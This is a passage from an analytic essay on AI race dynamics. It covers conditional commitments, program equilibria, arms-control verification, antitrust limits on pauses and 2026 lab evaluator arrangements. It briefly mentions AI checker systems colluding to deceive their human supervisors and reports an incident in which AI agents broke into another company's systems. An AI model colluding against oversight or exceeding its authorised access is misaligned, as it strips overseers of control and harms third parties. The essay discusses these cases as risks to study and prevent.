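A laboratory could give its rivals a similar hold by depositing money that it forfeits if it cuts corners. In the original table, cutting corners is always worth 1 extra point, so a deposit of 1.5 is enough to keep a laboratory careful. If both laboratories make the deposit, both take care and each gets 3. But a laboratory that makes the deposit alone gets 0, because its rival can cut corners without fear of a response, and it would have got 1 without the deposit. Neither wants to go first, so each has to promise to take care on the condition that the other does too.

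### Rules that read each other

A conditional promise seems circular. If A will take care only if B does, and B will take care only if A does, their promises don't determine what either will do. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a solution in which each player hands its decision to a program that can read the other player's program before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends this solution.

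Suppose laboratory A submits a program with the instruction "If the other program is identical to this one, take care. Otherwise, cut corners." If B submits the same text, both laboratories take care and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program cuts corners and B gets at most 1. Neither laboratory can gain by switching, so mutual care is an equilibrium, even though cutting corners was dominant in the original game. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

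| | B submits the conditional program | B always cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits the conditional program** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A always cuts corners** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A laboratory takes no risk by submitting the conditional program, because its worst payoff is 1, which it would have got anyway. Unlike in the stag hunt, it doesn't need to trust its rival. The programs reveal conduct before anyone acts, so neither laboratory can exploit a delay in detection. Mutual corner-cutting remains an equilibrium, but neither laboratory has a good reason to insist on it.

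Tennenholtz's program is fragile, because a stray comma in B's copy would set off a race. Duclaux and colleagues describe a more robust version from Critch and colleagues (2022). This program searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will take care when facing it, and takes care only if it finds one. Critch and colleagues show that two such programs cooperate, rather than wait for each other forever, if the length limit is large enough. Because every proof is sound, no rival can trick them into being careful alone.

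### When the view is blurred

Real laboratories would see one another's rules imperfectly. Suppose each laboratory independently checks the other's rule, mistaking a cheat for a conditional cooperator with probability *m* and a conditional cooperator for a cheat with probability *f*. Two conditional cooperators then average 3 − 2*f* each, because false alarms sometimes lead one or both to cut corners. A cheat facing a conditional cooperator averages 1 + 3*m*. A laboratory therefore gains nothing by cheating as long as 3*m* + 2*f* is no more than 2.

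With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the arrangement survives even if the checks miss 60% of cheats. This high tolerance depends heavily on the modest payoff for cheating. With no false alarms, the checks can miss two-thirds of cheats when a lone corner-cutter gets 4, but only half when it gets 5. If the checks can't tell the two kinds of rule apart at all, the game becomes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma again.

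Duclaux and colleagues study blurred views more generally. In their model, each program receives probabilities for what the other program might be, and a designer decides how informative these are. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs gradually replaced less successful ones.

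They want to prevent this cooperation among AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work but might collude to deceive their human supervisors. Whether transparency is desirable depends on whether the agreement benefits people outside it. Competition law raises the same question about agreements between companies.

### Disclosure as part of a bargain

Conditional promises can also cover sharing information. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton add private information to earlier work on programs that read each other. Their players can commit to reveal what they know only if the other side's commitments meet certain conditions. They prove that, under suitable conditions, players who can make such commitments can capture all the gains from cooperation without a mediator.

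The race model shows why a laboratory might want this. Disclosure may make firms more willing to sign a windfall clause, but if two bitter enemies at *µ* = 3 reveal their levels and then fail to agree, the risk of disaster doubles. A laboratory could instead commit to reveal its level only to a rival that has already bound itself to share the prize, so that the level stays secret if the rival refuses.

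The same device could protect reports of accidents. A laboratory may hide a failed safety test because it fears rivals will use the news to win its customers. It might share the result with any laboratory that had committed to share its own failures and not to advertise anyone else's. This is more selective than general secrecy or general openness, but it depends on the recipient really being bound.

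### Showing a decision rule

Most of the difficulty comes from that assumption. Duclaux and colleagues say that a commitment device could be a company's bylaws or a country's constitution as well as software. People can read bylaws, but they can't run them to see what a board will decide in a crisis, and the board may amend them or be replaced.

Anthropic has published something close to a conditional promise. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at the frontier verifiably did so. The condition resembles the one in Tennenholtz's program, but the commitment is weaker because a company that only says it expects to do something loses little by doing otherwise.

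Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise would put its reputation at stake, but they find two weaknesses. AI might make a country so powerful that the penalties that restrain it today no longer matter, and a government's intentions may change through an election or the temptation that comes with new power.

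Laboratories near the end of a race would face the same problem. A deposit of 1.5 deters cheating while the lone corner-cutter's payoff is 4, but if that payoff grew to 10 as the finish approached, the deposit would have to exceed 7. Patell and Guest consider measures that would avoid both weaknesses by making the forbidden act difficult or impossible, but the strongest of these depend on technology that nobody has built. They are more hopeful about cases where adversaries are unsure what the United States could do or wants to do, because a modest improvement in trust might then prevent a war.

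### Commitments to threats

A laboratory that can bind itself to cooperate can also use binding commitments to extort its rival. Suppose A submits a program that responds to B's choice. If B always takes care, the program takes care half the time and cuts corners the other half. Otherwise, it always cuts corners. B averages 1.5 by giving in and gets 1 by resisting, so it gives in, and A averages 3.5.

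In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet study two players who can make their commitments conditional on each other's. They prove that any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory can guarantee itself 1, so mutual care at 3 each can be an equilibrium, but so can A's extortion at 3.5 and 1.5 or an all-out race at 1 each.

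The theorem shows that conditional commitments remove the obstacle to cooperation but do not determine which bargain the laboratories reach. If both submit the extortionate program, each demands a perfectly careful rival, neither gets one, and both cut corners. The ability to commit may even start a race to commit first, because whoever makes the first demand leaves the other to accept it or suffer, as the blindfolded driver did. That risk is a reason to negotiate the terms before anyone is bound.

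### Agreeing on terms

By September 2026, the wish to slow down had spread well beyond the Davos panel. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours one Saturday, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development, though they still had to settle what that meant.

Amodei wants legislation to slow the most advanced AI work, including speed limits that would prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. He still regards stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years,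 far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement among American companies alone would not last long enough.

Both want AI to advance more slowly, but a promise that satisfies one might not satisfy the other. Amodei's terms would let development continue at a controlled speed, and a laboratory that had promised to hold back only if everyone paused would treat that as a reason to keep racing. They disagree partly about facts, such as how long safety research will take, and sharing evidence might narrow that disagreement. They also disagree about whether an accident or a hostile government in the lead is the worse danger, and they could share everything they know and still disagree about that.

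### When a promise breaks the law

American companies that did agree on terms could be taken to court under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts condemn the agreement without considering its justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause looks like such an agreement, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

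Courts may not accept safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. Felstead cites a case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make engineering dangerous. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more receptive to a defence based on catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

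The legal risk depends on how firmly the laboratories bind themselves. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a laboratory pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others pause work on similar models. If each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but each has little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal contract would bind them much more firmly but carry much more legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The features that make a promise credible, such as notice to the other parties and consequences for defection, are also evidence that an agreement exists.

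The suspicion in competition law is justified, since customers paid for any restraint the Danish concrete plants achieved. Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop at specified danger levels, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### When voluntary pledges are enough

A legal requirement can also do harm if it stops worthwhile risk-taking. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a short race for one large prize, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Suppose that skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a probability *p* of losing everything.

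Two reckless developers share the prize just as two careful ones do, but they get it in two-thirds of the time, so they earn 1.5(1 − *p*) times as much per unit of time. The two developers are better off both being careful only if *p* is above 33%.

A developer deciding alone faces a harder choice, because recklessness brings the whole prize instead of half against a careful rival, and half instead of nothing against a reckless one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, a reckless developer gets three times as much of the prize on average as a careful one, or 4.5 times as much per unit of time. Careful behavior therefore spreads only when *p* is above 78%.

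| Chance that recklessness ruins a developer | What developers do | What is best for them together | Effect of requiring care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Cutting corners | Costs more than it saves |
| 33% to 78% | Cut corners | Care | Improves their outcome |
| Above 78% | Take care | Care | None needed |

At a 10% risk, a rule that made both developers careful would cut their earnings by about a quarter. The risk zones also depend on how much speed a developer gains by skipping safety. If skipping safety doubled a developer's speed, a requirement would help when the risk was between 50% and 83%.

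The result holds for the developers' own payoffs, which is a severe limitation. By this measure, a race with a 30% chance of disaster needs no regulation. Han and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold when the developers share the setback. But if the technology might kill bystanders, the developers' payoffs are a poor measure of whether regulation is worthwhile.

Reciprocity can sometimes replace regulation. Han and colleagues model developers who begin carefully and then copy their rival's last move. These developers do well in a long race, where steady earnings matter more than the final prize. They don't change the thresholds in a short race, where a developer who responds only after a rival has rushed may already have lost.

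A later paper by Han and others, *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), proposes letting developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and punishing only those who sign and then break it. Developers who never sign can still take risks, so the rule does not suppress useful risk-taking. In the model, this leads to good outcomes across all short races. The scheme requires someone who can detect and punish violations.

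The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary in this sense. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies later agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January 2027. These milestones concern audits and internal controls, and none limits how fast a company may advance.

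## Verification and enforcement: what institutions would have to do

The six companies that signed the White House accord could one day agree to advance no faster than safety research allows. Someone would then have to decide what counts as too fast, check whether any company was exceeding that pace, and respond if one was. An institution running such an agreement would have five tasks.

1. **Define the forbidden conduct.** If the companies promised only to avoid "reckless development", each could call its own work careful and nobody could prove otherwise. A precise rule can also miss its target. If it limited only the size of training runs, a company could spend the computing power it saved on improving its models after training.
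2. **Cover every capable actor.** If five companies slow down and the sixth doesn't, the sixth may win the race. The five can foresee this, so they may refuse to sign without it.
3. **Detect breaches before they pay.** If a secret project can build a decisive lead in six months, an inspector who finds it in the seventh is too late.
4. **Punish breaches credibly.** A company that expects its rivals to complain and then carry on as before loses little when they catch it.
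5. **Reward those who stay in.** A company in last place has little reason to accept rules that keep it there unless it gets something in return.

### Why arms control is rare

States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races are expensive and they can prove that they aren't arming by letting inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned missiles also learn how well the base is defended, and their government could use that knowledge in a war.

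Suppose a state gains 3 points by arming secretly if its rival doesn't catch it and loses 2 if the rival does. It will comply as long as the chance of detection is at least 60%. The rival gets 4 points by keeping the agreement, but it could use what its inspectors learn to attack instead. The value of attacking rises in proportion to the chance of detection, reaching 5 points if inspectors see everything, so the rival will keep the agreement as long as that chance is no more than 80%. Inspections that catch between 60% and 80% of cheating therefore satisfy both sides. But if full access made an attack worth 8 points, the rival would attack once the chance of detection passed 50%, and no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

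In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing except whether a state is arming, however tempting it is to cheat. A state that learns of cheating at once can respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it risks nothing by signing. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm. The model leaves out the cost of inspections and the possibility of false alarms, both of which would make real agreements harder.

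Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so other countries could monitor construction through spies and newspapers, without inspections. Aircraft production was harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, but Britain opposed them because they would have exposed its shortage of war supplies, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

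Iraq had a similar problem after the 1991 Gulf War. To check that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, inspectors needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes and also protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Iraq suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it still had weapons to hide.

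Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not threatened the regime's security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones, and the 2003 war would not have happened. This probably goes too far. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that his officials did worry about that threat. But by Coe and Vaynman's own account, Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to resist permanent inspections.

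### Showing conduct while hiding know-how

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, describes the technical problem as proving compliance without becoming more vulnerable to espionage. One answer is to let inspectors learn whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. This secrecy helps the agreement work, because states that can protect their know-how have less reason to hide their conduct.

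American and Soviet negotiators took this approach in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could easily lose track of them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans eventually realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors see American radar and stealth technology.

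In the second round, the United States asked for continuous access to only one missile factory, at Votkinsk. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. Coe and Vaynman describe how the Americans devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations elsewhere, but the United States accepted that risk. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

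The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has rules called managed access that limit what inspectors can learn while they check a site. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another's site. Before the inspectors enter a sensitive area, staff may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also limit chemical tests to whether a sample contains a substance covered by the treaty, so that the inspectors don't learn what else is in it. If staff keep the inspectors out of a room, they must try to settle any doubts about it in another way.

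The host can also let inspectors choose a limited number of buildings to enter. Suppose a site has fifty buildings and the inspectors may enter any ten. If one building contains banned work, they have a 20% chance of finding it, but if the work is spread across five buildings, their chance rises to 69%. They are much more likely to find a programme large enough to matter, even though they never see forty buildings.

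The weakness of managed access is that a sheet used to cover a trade secret can also cover a violation. Nobody knows how well managed access would work against a determined cheat, because no member demanded a surprise inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years.

An AI laboratory could let an inspector confirm that it had finished its safety tests before continuing a training run, without telling its rivals how it trains its models. Inspection is harder when the same fact reveals both whether a laboratory is complying and how it does its work. For example, the amount of computing power a laboratory uses may show that it is breaking a speed limit, but rivals could also learn from it how much its results required. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving a third party full access and letting it report only whether the inspected side is complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party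 to notice violations and keep everything else secret.

### One treaty with inspectors and one without

By mid-1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty while each watched the other do it. Inspections continued until 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build missiles of the banned type.

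The treaty shows that hostile powers can accept intrusive inspections and verify each other's disarmament. The inspections may not have caused the disarmament, though, because relations were improving and the Soviet Union wanted to spend less on weapons. Inspections had ended before the later dispute, but continuing them might not have prevented it. The United States detected what it considered a violation without inspectors, and five years of complaints didn't change Russia's behaviour. Governments can also be slow to accuse a treaty partner if they value the treaty more than they fear the breach.

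The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspection system. The Soviet Union had helped draft it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention was also poor at punishing violations, since members could take their suspicions to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

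The Soviet case shows that a government can sign a ban and violate it on a huge scale for many years. Inspectors might not have stopped the programme, because factories use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and biological weapons. Members later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and military secrets, the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe.

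A simple comparison of the two treaties exaggerates what inspectors can achieve, because states tend to agree to inspections where inspections are likely to work. Missiles are much easier to count than microbes, and AI has something in common with both. A large training run needs a data centre that an inspector can visit, but once a model exists, someone can copy it onto equipment that fits in a room.

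### Trading knowledge for restraint

Detection and punishment give an actor reasons not to cheat on an agreement, but it may still have no reason to join. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, studies a possible reward for joining, in which a state that is behind in a technology race stops pursuing its most dangerous goal and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

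In the model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI. In each round, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, one more discovery produces transformative AI, which greatly benefits the state that develops it first and greatly harms the other. Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both return to racing.

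The lagging state gets a growing stock of knowledge without doing the research itself, and the leader ensures that it finishes first. Accidents also become rarer, because only the leader experiments and the lagging state receives methods that have already been tested.

The pact may hold only within a range of capability gaps. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is two behind, both states keep the pact. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing, because it no longer fears being overtaken. The range is wider for some other values. A laggard that is far enough behind will give up without a pact if new discoveries bring little immediate benefit, but no gap will prevent a race if the benefit is very large.

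The pact can also fail if the stakes are too low. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's cost in the same example from 4 to 1, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it won't share at any gap. A windfall clause calms a race by making defeat less painful, so a government that tried both policies might find that one weakened the other.

The leader could offer money instead, but a laggard that received it all at once could spend it on racing. Regular payments may fail too, because the leader pulls further ahead while it pays. Suppose that in three years the laggard will be too far behind to threaten the leader. The leader will then stop paying, so a laggard that foresees this should start racing after two years, while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so the arrangement may never begin. In *The IAEA Solution*, shared knowledge avoids this problem because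 the laggard can still threaten to resume racing.

Stafford and Trager also consider cases where one side can cheat in secret. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, the pact can still survive when transformative AI is probably far away or when accidents are likely or severe. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share on a fixed schedule. This can fail through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing lately may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

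The model for the pact is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a treaty that let five powers keep theirs, and negotiators added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager note that about forty countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They attribute part of this to the treaty, but some countries also relied on a nuclear ally for protection. They also cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, and that states joining the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme.

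The same danger exists in AI, where useful knowledge and dangerous knowledge may be hard to separate. If a pact collapsed, the laggard would keep everything it had received. A leader could reduce this risk by sharing safety methods and finished applications before sharing anything that would help the laggard build a more capable system.

### How growing computing power weakens an agreement

An agreement that works when countries sign it may not last, because growing computing power shortens the time available to respond to cheating. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, computing power doubles every six months.

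Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival does, both race and each gets 1. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than pausing, on average. But this would deter only a country that shares Gan's estimates and weighs them calmly. With that chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding.

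With these values and Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months. The table shows how other assumptions change the last month in which the pause can hold.

| Assumption | Last month |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Responding to cheating takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
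| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never holds |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much computing power | Never holds |

Cheaper monitoring matters most between near equals. Even the two countries in the last row could begin a pause if monitoring cost half as much. A shared safety programme also helps, by making the pause more valuable to both countries, but inspectors would then also have to verify the safety work.

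The threat to resume racing must also be credible. In Gan's main example, a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe. In the scenario from which the model takes its timings, the chance is 80%, and a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. Its rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A penalty that didn't require anyone to race, such as cutting off the cheating country's supply of chips, would avoid this problem if it were severe enough.

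The model uses illustrative values and assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In the main example, a leader that never responded would still reach the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6. If the decisive advantage comes from finishing first, the follower has much less reason to cheat, and growing computing power need not end the agreement so soon.

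### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Current AI arrangements have made the most progress on detection. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI policy, and the company proposed legislation on testing the most advanced models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic wanted binding audits. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei also called for democratic countries to coordinate on AI. In September he committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators without waiting for a law, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to do the same.

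These evaluators work inside the company instead of testing a finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before release comes too late, because a company may already have been using a dangerous model internally for months. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The danger arose long before any final test would have happened. Apollo Research hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but its point about timing is sound.

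On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets about computing power and training. As the third party in this selective disclosure, METR can examine that information and publish its conclusions.

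The companies and the evaluators have disagreed about which information should stay confidential. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said that in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with decided for themselves what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

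One of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information a company most wants to protect may be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained a training method or an embarrassing failure. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the company, could check whether each redaction was justified.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible choices and welcomes the work, but says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because the assessors don't have the same access as an employee. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which sets a weaker standard than Altman's promise.

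Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now say less. The companies also choose their evaluators, and nobody has settled how to pay for the work, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

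### What the current arrangements leave out

The White House accord sets no limit, so even a perfect evaluator would have nothing to enforce. Amodei's proposed speed limits would come closer to an enforceable limit, but they would require a measure of how much of a laboratory's research its AI systems do by themselves. If "by themselves" were defined carelessly, a company could evade the limit by keeping a person nominally in charge.

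The accord covers six American companies and gives nobody the power to punish them. CNBC quotes President Trump praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A company might lose customers or recruits if a bad report about it were published, but that penalty is uncertain and would be small compared with the prize for building the most powerful AI. A careful company gains only a better reputation from the accord.

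Illinois has an audit law, which is a firmer basis for inspection than a pledge because a company can't withdraw from it. But a state can't send auditors into a laboratory in China, and an audit requirement doesn't oblige a company to slow down. An audit law would restrain a race only if it, or another law, also specified what a company must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

China is the other leading country in the race, and covering it would require an agreement with its government. On 25 September 2026, the United States announced that the two governments would open a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on advanced AI. These could help each government avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, and they might eventually lead to negotiations. The announcement contained no limits on development and no inspections, so by itself it gives neither country much reason to slow down.

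### Competition law and protection for incumbents

American companies can't easily fill these gaps by themselves because competition law may prevent a coordinated and verified pause, as Felstead warns. Verification could add to the legal risk. If the same evaluator worked at two companies and told each when the other planned to release its next model, a court might see the evaluator as a go-between in a cartel.

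Selective disclosure would also reduce this risk. The evaluator could publish which safety tests each company had completed and keep prices, customers and release dates confidential. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. That would protect trade secrets and might reassure competition lawyers, but would make it harder to judge every laboratory by the same standard.

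Critics also object that safety rules protect the companies that are already ahead. A $2 million audit is trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue but would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. CNBC reports that critics compare the present arrangements to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

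Part of this charge is hard to answer because the rules may reduce danger partly by limiting the number of competitors. In several race models, adding teams makes disaster more likely. A rule that keeps out entrants could therefore make the race safer while also making the leaders richer. The public might reasonably accept that bargain only if the rule also restrains the leaders, for example by requiring them to stop when they fail a test.

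Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by paying for their audits or exempting them. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for instance, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An exemption based on revenue could miss a small company with a very capable model. An exemption based on computing power would track the danger more closely, but lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold as better methods let developers do more with the same computing power.
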